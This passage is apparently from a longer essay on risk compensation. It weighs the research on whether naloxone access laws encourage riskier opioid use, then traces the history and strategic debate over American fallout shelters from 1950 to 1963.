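In return for the extension, clients must now show identification proving that they live in the area the exchange serves, according to The Indiana Citizen. Before, they could swap syringes anonymously. Most of the clients whom Packham studied in Portsmouth lived in or next to the town, so the rule probably isn't needed to keep out drug users from far away. It will turn away people who have no fixed address or are afraid to give their names, and some of them will go back to sharing syringes, while clients who still come won't inject any less.

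## Naloxone and the claim that it encourages riskier drug use

Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose. Opioids such as heroin and fentanyl kill by slowing breathing until it stops, and naloxone blocks their effect long enough to restore it. A bystander can inject naloxone or spray it into the person's nose. It has no recreational use, and it can't help people who overdose alone, because they pass out before they can take it.

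Naloxone offers the clearest test of risk compensation in climate, drug and civil defense policy. It makes each injection less likely to kill, and if people respond by injecting more, the number of deaths reflects both changes. Judging a syringe exchange, by contrast, means weighing HIV cases against overdoses. American states also made naloxone easier to get in different years, so researchers can compare them using death records, which don't depend on what people tell a survey.

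New Mexico passed the first naloxone access law in 2001, and by mid-2017 every state had one. Some laws protect bystanders from lawsuits. Others let doctors prescribe naloxone to a drug user's friends or family. The broadest laws create a "standing order", which lets any resident buy naloxone at a pharmacy without seeing a doctor.

Maine's governor, Paul LePage, vetoed a naloxone standing order bill in 2016, but legislators overrode him. AJMC reported that he said naloxone doesn't truly save lives but "merely extends them until the next overdose". He took a bleak view of addiction, but he didn't suggest in this remark that naloxone makes anyone more reckless, so it isn't a moral hazard argument.

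### Riskier use and longer lives

The best-known study of the question is *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, a 2018 working paper by the economists Doleac and Mukherjee. They gave two reasons why naloxone might increase drug use. People may take more opioids, or stronger ones, because an overdose is less likely to kill them, and people whom naloxone revives may go on using drugs.

Only the first of these is moral hazard, because it requires people to change their behavior in response to the protection. If a woman who injects twice a day survives an overdose and goes back to injecting twice a day, there is more drug use than if she had died, but her behavior hasn't changed. A surgeon who saves a smoker's life increases cigarette sales in the same way, and nobody counts that against the operation. The statistician Andrew Gelman made this objection in *The moral hazard of quantitative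 social science* (2018). The paper's abstract had listed the survival of drug users among the routes to an unintended increase in drug use, and he pointed out that the purpose of the laws is to keep them alive.

Doleac and Mukherjee acknowledged that they could not separate the effect of people taking more risks from the effect of more drug users surviving. A rise in a state's total drug use after a naloxone law is therefore not enough to show moral hazard. Researchers would also have to show that individuals use more drugs, or use them more dangerously, than they did before.

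Naloxone could encourage riskier drug use. Doleac and Mukherjee cite evidence that people buy less alcohol, marijuana and heroin when prices rise, so addiction doesn't make people indifferent to costs. They also cite a 2006 study which found that HIV treatment more than doubled patients' number of sexual partners. But HIV treatment makes people feel well, whereas naloxone causes sudden withdrawal. In interviews for *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan'd*, drug users who had been through it described nausea, vomiting and severe pain, and said they would go to great lengths to avoid it. Naloxone also ends the high the person paid for, and it works only if somebody else is there to give it. People therefore have good reason not to count on it when deciding how much to inject.

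### What Doleac and Mukherjee found

Like Packham's study of syringe exchanges, the paper uses a difference-in-differences design, here comparing places whose state had just adopted a naloxone law with places whose state had not yet done so. In simplified form, the model for each place and month is

outcome = *β* × law + place effect + month effect + state trend + controls.

The variable "law" is 0 before the state's law takes effect and 1 afterward. As in Packham's study, the place and month effects remove lasting local differences and national changes. Each state also has its own straight-line trend, and the controls include police numbers and other opioid laws. The coefficient *β* measures the jump that remains after these adjustments when the law takes effect. It is the effect of the law only if nothing else affecting drug use changed in the same states at about the same time.

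Doleac and Mukherjee focused on towns and cities with at least 40,000 people, mostly between 2010 and 2015. After naloxone laws took effect, opioid-related emergency room visits rose by 15 percent, arrests for possessing opioids by 17 percent, arrests for selling them by 27 percent, and opioid-related theft by 30 percent. The rise in opioid-related theft amounted to about 0.4 extra thefts a month per million residents, and the change in total theft was too small to distinguish from chance.

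Opioid deaths did not change overall. In the Midwest they rose by 14 percent, and deaths involving fentanyl rose by 84 percent, although the fentanyl estimate is much less certain. Total opioid deaths also rose in the South and fell in the Northeast and West, but none of these changes was statistically significant.

The regional results depend heavily on single states. When the researchers left out Michigan, the increase in the Midwest was no longer significant. When they left out New York, the fall in the Northeast became a rise larger than the Midwest's. The regional results may therefore reflect events in those states more than the effects of naloxone. The researchers suggest another explanation for the variation: deaths rose where drug treatment was scarce and fell where it was plentiful. But they didn't have enough data to be sure that the two kinds of place differed.

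Other checks support the study. As in Packham's study, the outcomes showed no unusual trend beforehand, and deaths from other causes (in this study, suicide, heart disease and traffic accidents) didn't change afterward.

In March 2018 Doleac told CNN that the laws, as states were carrying them out, "may be making things worse" (Batten School, *Batten's Doleac to CNN*). The journal version of the paper, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022), is more cautious. Doleac and Mukherjee removed "moral hazard" from the title and mention of the Midwest from the abstract. They still reported more emergency visits and more theft, but they now described "no net measurable reduction" in deaths and said that naloxone has a clear and important role in harm reduction.

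The word "measurable" matters because the 2018 paper could have missed a real effect on deaths. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 8 percent to a rise of about 10 percent, so the data are consistent with a law that prevented one opioid death in 15 or one that caused a similar number.

### What "no net effect" would require

Suppose the laws' true effect on deaths was zero. By the break-even formula, if the laws made each use 30 percent less deadly, use must have risen by 43 percent, an enormous increase. If they made each use only 2 percent less deadly, use need only have risen by about 2 percent, which is too small to detect. And if the laws put no naloxone within reach of drug users, deaths would stay the same without any change in behavior. Researchers can't distinguish between these possibilities from death counts alone, so they also need to know how much naloxone people had.

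Leana Wen, then Baltimore's health commissioner, made this criticism in CNBC's *A controversial study suggests anti-overdose med naloxone increases reckless opioid use* (2018), saying that passing a law doesn't immediately give everyone easy access. Baltimore's main program, for example, handed out about 500 naloxone kits a year from 2010 to 2014, about 2,500 in 2015 and more than 9,300 in 2016. Maryland's law took effect in October 2015, and the study's data end that December, so they miss most of the increase. The same problem affects much of the country, because by the study's own dates 21 states' laws took effect during 2015, leaving ten months or less of data on each.

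Some laws did greatly increase access. In Ohio, the number of naloxone orders that pharmacies dispensed rose by 2,328 percent after the state let pharmacists supply it without a prescription, according to *Association Between a State Law Allowing Pharmacists to Dispense Naloxone*. But the number was very low to begin with, and we can't infer from Ohio what happened in other states.

Doleac and Mukherjee had anticipated Wen's criticism. They had no national data on who received naloxone, so they used a 7 percent rise in Google searches for the drug as a sign that the laws had some effect. They argued that slow distribution would push their estimates toward zero. This is correct, and it could explain why deaths didn't fall. But slow distribution would also make the rise in emergency visits harder to attribute to moral hazard, because drug users without naloxone nearby had little reason to feel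 safer.

Some people revived with naloxone go to the hospital when they would otherwise have died, and another common reply is that these survivors inflate the emergency figures. They do, but they can't explain much of the increase. At the study's average death rate, a state with 5 million city residents would have had about 107 opioid deaths a quarter. If naloxone had prevented a tenth of those deaths and every survivor had gone to the hospital, there would have been about 11 extra visits. The study estimated 266 extra visits, compared with an average of about 1,900 opioid-related emergency visits per state each quarter. Some survivors would overdose again, but each would have to return implausibly often to make up the difference.

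A change in how often people call an ambulance could have a larger effect, but the evidence suggests that it would reduce visits. In a survey of drug users near Pittsburgh, people reported calling 911 in 34 percent of overdoses before they received naloxone and training, and in 10 percent afterward. Since neither survivors nor ambulance calls explain the extra visits, either people took more risks or something else sent them to the hospital.

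### Fentanyl and the timing of the laws

The most likely alternative explanation is fentanyl. Most states passed their naloxone access laws between 2013 and 2016, as fentanyl was spreading through the heroin supply. An article in The Conversation argued that Doleac and Mukherjee couldn't control for this, because data on fentanyl are unusually unreliable. McKenna's objection to Packham applies here too, since fentanyl deaths may have prompted legislators to expand access to naloxone.

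The paper's checks don't rule this out. Fentanyl can arrive suddenly, without any earlier trend, and it doesn't cause heart disease or car crashes.

Doleac and Mukherjee suggested that naloxone might have encouraged the use of fentanyl by making people less careful about where their heroin came from. Deaths rose in the Midwest but not in the West, where, as the paper notes, much of the heroin is a sticky "black tar" that doesn't mix easily with fentanyl. They thought this might have prevented western users from seeking stronger drugs in response to the laws. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require moral hazard, is that less fentanyl was reaching western users, so it didn't push deaths up when the laws took effect.

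Alexeev (2026) re-analyzed the study in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)* and reports that he could not verify the origin of the Google figures, that some dates for the laws were wrong and that the statistical tests were invalid. After correcting these problems, he used a triple-difference design, which adds a further comparison group to remove local changes unrelated to the laws, and found no increase in opioid emergency admissions. He called the result "a very precise zero" in an interview with Filter, a magazine sympathetic to harm reduction (*Replication Study Refutes Naloxone "Moral Hazard" Paper*).

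Alexeev found no effect of naloxone laws on emergency admissions. If he is right, the case for moral hazard loses its best evidence. The remaining evidence is weaker, because arrests depend on what the police decide to pursue, and the lack of an overall change in deaths could also mean that the laws did very little. However, finding no effect on admissions doesn't show that the laws saved lives.

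### Studies that found fewer deaths

Other researchers have found that the laws reduced deaths. *With a Little Help from My Friends* (Rees, Sabia and colleagues, 2019) used state death records from 1999 to 2014 and found that opioid deaths were 9 to 10 percent lower after a naloxone law. The reduction came mainly from states that acted before 2011, when fentanyl was rare. A 2017 working paper by Rees and colleagues also found little evidence that the laws increased recreational use of prescription painkillers. A 2018 study by McClellan and colleagues, quoted by Drug Policy Facts, found 14 percent fewer overdose deaths in states with naloxone laws and no significant link between the laws and nonmedical opioid use.

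The details of a law seem to matter a great deal. Abouk, Pacula and Powell separated laws that let pharmacists dispense naloxone on their own authority from weaker ones, such as those limiting sales to people in certain treatment programs. They found that only the stronger laws greatly increased the supply of naloxone. According to RAND's *Allowing Pharmacists to Directly Dispense Opioid Antidote Can Sharply Cut Opioid Overdose Deaths* (2019), overdose deaths in states with the stronger laws were 27 percent lower in the second year and 34 percent lower after that. The weaker laws had little effect. We would expect this if naloxone saves lives and a law helps only once people have the drug. Doleac and Mukherjee, by contrast, treated third-party prescriptions and standing orders as the same policy, so their average may combine effective laws with ineffective ones.

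The estimated 34 percent fall in deaths is uncertain, because only nine states had the stronger laws by 2016 and the margin of error runs from roughly 10 to 58 percent. Abouk and colleagues also found a 15 percent rise in nonfatal emergency visits, the same as Doleac and Mukherjee did, but couldn't tell how much of it came from people who would otherwise have died. If visits outnumbered deaths by as much as in Doleac and Mukherjee's data, prevented deaths would account for only a small part of the rise. Even so, if deaths did fall by about a third, any extra risk-taking offset only part of the laws' benefit.

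Peet, Powell and Pacula (2024), in *Using Policy and Innovation to Improve Life-Saving Access to Naloxone*, suggest that the effect of naloxone access laws depended on the form of the drug. Narcan, the first naloxone nasal spray that federal regulators approved, went on sale in 2016 and let untrained bystanders treat an overdose without a needle. In states that let pharmacists dispense naloxone, supplies increased far more after Narcan arrived than after the laws themselves. Deaths from opioids other than fentanyl and similar synthetics then fell significantly, although the laws had not reduced these deaths before. The lack of an earlier effect is hard to reconcile with the large early reductions that Powell and Pacula reported in 2019, though the two papers count different deaths. Narcan's timing is another possible reason Doleac and Mukherjee saw no benefit, since their data end just before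 it became available.

Some of the later evidence is unfavorable. *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* found that deaths from synthetic opioids, heroin and cocaine rose after states adopted several policies, including naloxone laws. The study suggests that such policies may have pushed people toward illegal drugs. This makes sense for restrictions on prescription painkillers, which leave dependent patients looking for another supply, but it's hard to see why an antidote would have the same effect. The spread of fentanyl is again a more natural explanation.

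Together, these studies suggest that naloxone laws are more likely to reduce deaths moderately than to increase them, but they don't establish the size of the reduction. About 42,000 Americans died of opioid overdoses in 2016. If the laws reduce deaths by 9 percent, roughly 4,000 more people would have died that year without them. The effect may have been smaller by then, because Rees and colleagues found it mainly in states that passed their laws before fentanyl spread.

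Even if Doleac and Mukherjee's original results were correct, they wouldn't justify withholding naloxone. The Incidental Economist's *Should Doctors Use Naloxone Even If It Doesn't Save Lives?* argued this, and Doleac and Mukherjee's paper makes the same point and recommends more drug treatment alongside naloxone. If extra drug use exactly cancels the benefit, removing naloxone would save no lives on balance. It would probably cause more deaths at first, because people who had become used to taking more risks wouldn't all stop immediately.

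### Following the same people before and after

Researchers can avoid the problem of survivors by asking the same people about their drug use before and after they receive naloxone, since a rise in one person's use can't be caused by more people being alive. Tse, Djordjevic and colleagues (2022), in *Does naloxone provision lead to increased substance use?*, reviewed seven such studies with 2,578 participants. Five of the studies measured heroin use, and none found an overall increase. Of the four that looked at overdoses, three found no change and one found fewer opioid-related emergency visits.

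Few of those studies adjusted for other changes in people's lives, such as entering treatment. *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training* (Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues, 2023), a later study from Melbourne, adjusted for such changes using yearly interviews with people who inject drugs. Of the 1,328 participants, only 189 had usable interviews from both before and after they learned to use naloxone and took some home.

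These 189 people reported an average of 10.0 injections a week before the training and 12.9 afterward. That rise does not by itself show risk compensation, because the simple averages give more weight to people with many early interviews, and drug use also changes over the years for other reasons. After comparing each person with their own earlier answers and adjusting for housing, income, treatment and other factors, the researchers estimated a 9 percent fall in injecting, with a margin of error from a 31 percent fall to a 20 percent rise.

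A 20 percent rise in injections would cancel the benefit only if naloxone cut the risk of death per injection by less than about 17 percent. The study therefore makes a large net increase in deaths unlikely, but it can't rule out that extra injections would cancel the benefit if naloxone's protection is weak. Participants injected alone about 38 percent of the time both before and after the training. People who were relying on naloxone would have had a good reason to have someone there to give it to them.

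These studies also have limits. People may understate their drug use to the staff who supply the naloxone, and a study of people who already inject can't detect new users. The Melbourne study didn't measure fentanyl use. Colledge-Frisby and colleagues describe one set of American interviews in which some people in residential treatment said that they or their friends had taken more risks because naloxone was available. Everyone interviewed for *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan'd* denied doing so, though some thought that other drug users might. Corner and Pidgeon's participants also expected moral hazard more readily in other people than in themselves.

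### Overdose deaths since 2023

In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a naloxone nasal spray for sale without a prescription, as *Implementation of Medication Disposal Programs and Availability of Same-Day Naloxone* notes. The overdose death rate for all drugs fell by almost 30 percent between 2022 and 2024, according to SHADAC's *U.S. Overdose Death Rate Dropped Nearly 30% in Two Years*. There were 69,973 overdose deaths in 2025, down from 81,313 in 2024, according to provisional federal figures reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Overdose Deaths Drop 14% as Cartel Drug Threat Endures* (2026).

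The fall in deaths is at least some evidence that easy access to naloxone did not make people so reckless that many more of them died. It could still have done so if something else reduced deaths by even more than these figures suggest.

The decline in overdose deaths is much weaker evidence that over-the-counter naloxone saved these lives. The spray became available without a prescription everywhere at once, so researchers can't compare states with and without it. Most of the decline was in deaths involving fentanyl, which could mean that naloxone was reaching more people, but also that dealers were selling less fentanyl or weaker mixtures. Years of very high mortality may also have reduced the number of people most at risk. *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026), a summary of two years of research, draws parallels with the decline in homicides, which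 naloxone can't have caused.

Overdose deaths fell by an estimated 12 percent nationally in the year to March 2026, but reported deaths rose in 430 counties (Jennings, 2026, *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*). People in those counties could also buy naloxone without a prescription, so the change in the law can't by itself explain why deaths rose there and fell elsewhere.

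## American fallout shelters, 1950 to 1963

In the 1950s and early 1960s, Americans argued over whether to build shelters for a nuclear war that had never happened, so they had no data comparable to the overdose deaths that researchers could count before and after a naloxone law. Shelters are part of civil defense, the protection of civilians from enemy attack. Supporters thought shelters would save millions of lives if war came. Some opponents thought they would make war more likely, and since a nuclear war could kill tens of millions of people, even a small increase in its likelihood might outweigh the lives that shelters saved.

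### From Bert the Turtle to the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and at the end of 1950 the US government set up the Federal Civil Defense Administration (FCDA) to prepare the public for an attack. The agency expected families to protect themselves. *Survival Under Atomic Attack*, the government's 1950 booklet, assumed that readers could wash off radioactive contamination with unlimited hot showers. From 1951 a cartoon turtle called Bert taught schoolchildren to "duck and cover". In 1952 three convoys of trucks took an exhibition about atomic attack to about seventy cities, where 1.1 million people saw it, according to *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality* (Oakes, 1993).

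The agency had little money for anything more. Its head, Millard Caldwell, spoke of sheltering everyone in the country, which Congress considered far too expensive. Between 1951 and 1953, Congress granted only about 10 percent of what President Truman requested for civil defense, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fear of Fallout*. Officials did plan protected sites where the federal government could keep working during a war. Oakes points out that taxpayers would fund the government's protection while having to provide their own.

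The hydrogen bomb soon made much of the early advice obsolete. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested one at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion, code-named Castle Bravo, had the force of 15 million tons of TNT, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. It also spread fallout, the radioactive dust from a nuclear explosion, much farther than scientists had expected. Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat fell ill, according to the National Park Service's *Civil Defense Through Eisenhower*. No affordable shelter would save people close to such an explosion. But fallout can drift hundreds of miles, and thick concrete or earth blocks most of its radiation, which weakens with time. So after a few years of planning to evacuate cities, officials turned to shelters where people outside the blast area could stay for about two weeks.

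In 1956 and 1957 Chet Holifield, a Democratic congressman from California, held hearings on civil defense and then proposed spending at least $20 billion on a national shelter system. The Federal Civil Defense Administration proposed $32 billion. The Gaither committee, which President Eisenhower had appointed to review defense strategy, recommended $25 billion. Eisenhower rejected these proposals because he thought the money would be better spent elsewhere in defense. He also feared that a federal shelter system could help turn the country into a "garrison state", in which military needs override civil liberties.

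Congress was even less willing to pay. In 1957 it granted $39.3 million for civil defense after Eisenhower requested $130 million, according to a newspaper cited in *The Evolution of American Civilian Defense into Modern Emergency Management*. From 1958 the government encouraged people to build shelters at their own expense, and in 1959 it published *The Family Fallout Shelter*, a booklet with a design estimated to cost about $150. When John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961, the country had only about 1,500 home shelters, according to American Heritage's *The fallout-shelter craze of 1961* (1980).

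### Kennedy's speech and the shelter boom

In the summer of 1961, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev threatened to end Western access to West Berlin. On July 25, President Kennedy told a television audience of 50 million that the United States would use force if the Soviets did. He also said he hoped to tell every citizen how to protect his family in an attack. *The Atomic American* (Robey 2017), a history of how Americans responded to nuclear weapons, reports that Congress readily approved his request for an extra $207 million for civil defense.

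Public interest was enormous, especially after East Germany sealed the border in Berlin on August 13 and Khrushchev announced new nuclear tests on August 31. Civil defense offices handed out 22 million copies of *The Family Fallout Shelter*. *Life* magazine claimed that shelters could save 97 of every 100 Americans, though its editors backed away from the figure four months later. Hundreds of contractors began selling ready-made shelters at an average price of about $2,000.

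Very few people bought a home shelter. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, officials had distributed 260,000 copies of the booklet, but by November 19 only 19 people had applied for a permit to build one. A year after the boom began, the Federal Housing Administration had received 3,500 requests for shelter loans. Nobody knows how many shelters families built, partly because customers often insisted on secrecy. Robey cites two estimates of the share of Americans who had built one, 0.4 percent and 2 percent.

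Cost and quality discouraged many people from getting shelters. A Buffalo newspaper found that a contractor would charge about $750 for a shelter the government had priced at $225. One civil defense official inspected 30 home shelters and found that 27 did not meet the minimum requirements.

Many people also thought home shelters were selfish. In August a hardware dealer in Austin, Texas, told reporters that he had stocked his shelter with rifles to keep the neighbors out. A Jesuit priest, L. C. McHugh, defended the right to shoot intruders, and Angus Dun, the Episcopal bishop of Washington, called the idea "utterly immoral". Dun objected to how shelter owners would treat other people during an attack, and his objection would apply even if shelters had no effect on the chance of war. Public shelters would partly address this objection, and by early 1962 the government had shifted its emphasis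 to them.

Kennedy then asked Congress for $700 million for the next fiscal year, as part of a plan to shelter 180 million people, Time reported. But the Berlin crisis was easing, and the market for home shelters had collapsed. In April a bankrupt California company auctioned off nine shelters, including one to a man who wanted a darkroom. In May a Chicago manufacturer estimated that about 600 others had gone out of business. The Cuban missile crisis in October frightened people but did not revive the program. The government canceled its annual attack drill that year, and Portland, Oregon, closed its entire civil defense program in 1963. According to Robey, civil defense never regained broad support.

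### Refusing to take cover

Operation Alert, an annual drill, began in 1954. The 1955 exercise simulated a bombing that killed 8.2 million people. The president, the Cabinet and some 15,000 federal employees practiced running the country from 31 sites outside Washington. Some cities required everyone on the streets to take cover. In New York, pacifists and radical labor leaders refused, and police arrested them.

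Parents joined the protests in 1959, when two New York mothers, Mary Sharmat and Janice Smith, refused to take part in that year's drill. They then formed the Civil Defense Protest Committee, which recruited at playgrounds and schools. In May 1960 as many as 2,000 people across the city stayed in the streets and parks during the drill. Many brought children, playpens and tricycles because they correctly guessed that the police would not want to arrest whole families.

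The protesters argued that practicing for nuclear war made it thinkable. This is a normalization argument, since it concerns what drills teach people to accept. A New Yorker who opposed the state's plan for school shelters made a similar point in 1962, writing that the shelters would "delude people into accepting the inevitability of disaster". People who see nuclear attack as inevitable may see little reason to demand disarmament.

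The drills made nuclear war look manageable. In Canton, Ohio, in 1956, Boy Scouts and Girl Scouts played the patients while a hospital evacuated to a field site twenty miles away, and the local civil defense director marveled at how smoothly it went. In Wright City, Missouri, members of women's clubs served stew to families pretending to have fled a hydrogen bomb. George Meany, head of the country's largest labor federation, sent Eisenhower a telegram promising that no strikes would interfere with civil defense.

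But the drills also turned some people against nuclear weapons. Sharmat and Smith's committee presented its members as ordinary women with no other interest in politics, and Operation Alert gave them an occasion to protest. This is an example of risk salience, although two thousand protesters in a city of nearly eight million are weak evidence of how most people reacted.

### Bolder leaders and a frightened Moscow

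Other critics worried more about governments than about the public. The fullest statement of their case is *Civil defense* (Waskow, 1961), a pamphlet that the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization, published during the shelter boom. Arthur Waskow, a history graduate student and former congressional aide, wrote it after studying the strategies under debate in the Pentagon. He described two camps, and shelters were essential to one and dangerous to the other.

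"Counter-force" strategists, mostly in the Air Force, believed that each side in a nuclear war would aim at the other's missiles and bombers and mostly spare its cities. Fallout from these attacks would still drift over civilians, so they needed shelters. Some also wanted the United States to be able to strike first, for example if Soviet troops took West Berlin. They called for blast shelters and even underground cities, so that a president could issue an ultimatum without exposing the population to Soviet retaliation.

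Many Army and Navy officers disagreed. They wanted each side to have missiles that could survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines, and to leave its people unprotected. Neither side would then start a war, because the other could always retaliate by destroying its cities. Each government would in effect be offering its own people as hostages for its good behavior.

Shelters could provoke a rival that nobody intends to attack. If Americans have shelters, Soviet retaliation will kill fewer of them, so American leaders have less to lose by striking first. Soviet leaders can't tell whether the shelters are meant to protect Americans from a Soviet first strike or from retaliation for an American one. In a crisis, they may decide to fire their missiles before the United States can destroy them. American leaders know this, so they also have a reason to strike first. Either side could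 then start a war because it feared the other was about to.

Waskow also expected shelters to embolden American leaders, a form of risk compensation by a government. Counter-force strategists said that civil defense would "stiffen the national will", and he took this to mean that a future government would rather go to the brink of war than negotiate. The conservative magazine *National Review*, which favored shelters, wrote in 1961 that if war came, they would make it easier for the president "to touch the red button". It thought this would make Khrushchev's nuclear threats less effective. The psychologist Erich Fromm replied that any gain in deterrence would come with a higher probability of war. The two sides largely agreed that shelters would make Americans bolder, but disagreed about whether Moscow would back down.

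By the break-even formula, if shelters prevented half of the deaths from an attack, the chance of war would have to double to cancel the benefit. But the Soviets could also respond to shelters by preparing a larger attack, and Waskow pointed out that it was much easier to build a bigger bomb than to give a whole population more protection. If the larger attack would kill 50 percent more people without shelters, deaths with shelters would be 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the number expected from the original attack without them. The chance of war would then have to rise by only a third to cancel the benefit. Syringe exchanges don't have this problem, because HIV doesn't become more infectious in response to them.

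American shelters also did not protect people in other countries, who were in the same position as Peltzman's pedestrians. If Americans made up a third of the expected dead worldwide and shelters saved a quarter of them, total deaths would fall by a twelfth. A 9 percent rise in the chance of war would then cancel the benefit. Waskow thought poor countries downwind of a war, which couldn't afford their own shelters, would resent the American program as selfish.

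### Whether shelters would work

The most common objection was that shelters wouldn't save anyone. In early 1962 the Soviet defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, called them "nothing but coffins and tombs prepared in advance". Many American scientists were nearly as dismissive. Gerard Piel, the publisher of *Scientific American*, pointed out that a bomb exploded high in the air would produce little fallout but could start an enormous fire. He estimated that a 50-megaton bomb would set off a firestorm a hundred miles across, in which every home shelter would be a "firetrap". Other scientists thought people would have to stay underground for one to three months, not two weeks.

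Waskow went further and predicted that no American would be alive a year after a full-scale nuclear war. He expected those who left the shelters to find no clean water, little food, rampant disease and no undamaged country able to send enough help. Oakes later argued that following the government's advice, even just to take a hot shower after an attack, would require a working water plant, passable roads and employees who turned up for work. If all that survived, society would already have shown that it could recover, and civil defense would be unnecessary. If it didn't survive, civil defense would be impossible.

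These arguments are strong for a city under direct attack and much weaker for a town a hundred miles downwind. The town could still have its waterworks, police and local government, and lose most of its people to radiation if they stayed outdoors. The number of Americans in that position would have depended on the number and size of the bombs and where they exploded, which nobody could know in advance. The scientists showed that *Life*'s 97 percent was unrealistic, but they did not show that shelters would save nobody.

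The claim that shelters don't work is not a moral hazard argument, and it is hard to reconcile with the other objections. If everyone knows that shelters are useless, no president will take more risks because of them, and drills will reassure nobody. Waskow made both arguments without contradicting himself, because he separated what shelters do from what people believe about them. He thought shelters would fail to protect people, but that voters and officials who trusted them might still push a government toward war. Painted crosswalks pose the same problem, because they feel safer than they are. Malinovsky's contempt for the shelters doesn't entirely rule out a Soviet reaction, since Moscow could have considered them worthless and still worried that American leaders believed in them.

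Waskow's argument about belief does depend on people being fooled, and critics of shelters tried to prevent that. The physicist James Van Allen warned in November 1961 that optimistic newspaper articles were giving Americans "a false sense of security". The more people believed such warnings, the less reason there was to fear that shelters would make anyone reckless.

### Herman Kahn and the case for preparing

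The best-known defender of civil defense was Herman Kahn, a physicist and mathematician who directed the Hudson Institute, a national security research group. In his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, Kahn argued that a nuclear war would be an unprecedented but limited disaster, and that the number of deaths would depend partly on preparation. He expected most Americans to survive a war if the country had an adequate civil defense program, and wrote that the survivors would not "envy the dead". Critics found this monstrous. But shelters that reduced the deaths in a war from 80 million to 40 million would save 40 million people, even though the war would still be the worst catastrophe in American history.

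For most of the 1950s, the United States threatened to answer a Soviet attack with massive retaliation. According to Robey, by about 1960 Kahn, Henry Kissinger and Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, had come to think this threat too risky. It left no way to keep a war limited once one began, and it became harder to believe as Soviet forces grew. They favored sparing cities and using smaller weapons against military targets, which would give the Soviets a reason to do the same. Shelters would protect civilians if this restraint worked only in part. On this view, shelters were part of a strategy to make war less destructive without making it more likely.

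Waskow replied that weapons aimed at enemy missiles are most useful before the enemy launches those missiles, so both sides would be under pressure to shoot first. He also argued that a limited war would not stay limited once the first bombs had destroyed the communications that commanders needed to control it. Both are strong objections, but mainly to the missiles and the plans for using them. The United States could have built fallout shelters without aiming anything at Soviet missile bases, and shelters alone would have given Moscow much less cause for alarm.

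Kennedy defended shelters as insurance. He told Congress in May 1961 that a war might start through an irrational attack, a miscalculation or an accident, and that the threat of retaliation could not prevent this. Shelters would then save lives in a war they had not helped cause. This is probably the best argument for them, because it doesn't require guessing how Soviet leaders would interpret the building of shelters.

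Other defenders went further, including the Gaither committee, which said in 1957 that shelters would "forcibly augment our deterrent power". That claim is hard to reconcile with the assurance that shelters wouldn't provoke anyone. Shelters could deter Soviet leaders only if those leaders paid attention to them, and leaders who paid close attention might be frightened instead. In 1959 T. E. Phipps, an analyst at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned that a "defense race" could be as destabilizing as an arms race. Supporters who predicted deterrence and critics who predicted panic both mostly had to guess at Soviet thinking.

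### How civil defense affected Americans

Oakes argues that the government promoted civil defense because it needed the public to tolerate nuclear deterrence. American threats were credible only if Americans were willing to risk a nuclear war, and they would accept that risk only if they thought they could survive one. So civil defense officials presented an attack as a set of practical problems that sensible families and well-run towns could solve. During Operation Alert in 1955, the White House set up a press center in Richmond, Virginia, kept reporters away from the relocation sites and supplied them with its own news of the exercise. If Oakes is right, officials deliberately created a kind of moral hazard by using the promise of protection to make people accept a dangerous policy.

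His evidence about the officials is good, because it includes their own planning documents and Cabinet minutes. His evidence about the public is much weaker. Friendly news coverage and Meany's telegram show that the official message reached people, but not that it changed their views on deterrence. Americans who feared the Soviet Union might have supported nuclear weapons just as strongly without hearing that message.

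The exercises did not make Eisenhower bolder. In June 1955, after the first large Operation Alert, he told the Cabinet that the ordinary ways of running the country would not work after such an attack. In January 1956, after reading a study of a possible war, he wrote in his diary that the size of the Soviet stockpile, not American defenses, would mainly limit the damage. Recovery would be "a business of digging ourselves out of ashes". He suggested that the Soviet general staff run a similar exercise, because it might give them pause. This is risk salience in the person with the most power to start a war, and the opposite of what the strategic critics feared, though he was only one president and perhaps already a cautious one. The public drills continued anyway, which supports Oakes's view that their purpose was to reassure people.

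Civil defense may also have taught the public to distrust nuclear policy. Heibel (2023), in *Unintended Protection Factor*, argues that official booklets and seminars on fallout shelters made Americans more aware of what radioactive dust could do, and so more skeptical of the government's nuclear tests. This is plausible, because a booklet that explains the danger of fallout from a Soviet bomb also gives readers a reason to worry about fallout from tests in Nevada. But official advice probably added to a concern that already existed. The Castle Bravo test had been international news in 1954, and the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, which campaigned against testing, had about 25,000 members by the summer of 1958, a year before *The Family Fallout Shelter* appeared.

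The evidence from 1961 has the same problem. In November, at the height of the shelter debate, about 50,000 women in 60 cities marched against nuclear weapons with a new group called Women Strike for Peace. Kennedy's talk of shelters had frightened people, and Robey finds that many came to see peace as the only real protection. But the Soviet Union had also just resumed nuclear testing, which could have prompted the march by itself.

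Opinion surveys don't settle whether shelters made Americans readier for war. In September 1961, 53 percent of Americans expected a war within five years, up from 19 percent in August 1959. Surveys from the 1950s to the 1970s found strong support for the idea of civil defense, though few people acted on it. None of the surveys Robey cites shows whether supporters of shelters were readier for war than other people. Even if they were, the shelters might not have been the cause, because someone who wanted to stand up to Moscow over Berlin could favor both shelters and missiles for that reason. Researchers could have tested this better by telling only some people about a shelter program, as later researchers did with geoengineering, and then asking everyone how far the country should go to defend Berlin.

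### A war that did not happen

History cannot show which side was right. The nuclear war both sides feared did not happen, so no attack tested whether shelters would have saved millions of lives. The United States also built too few shelters to find out whether they would have made its leaders reckless or frightened Moscow into striking first. Waskow would have hoped for peace with hardly any shelters, but Kahn would also have expected it if the chance of war was low all along.

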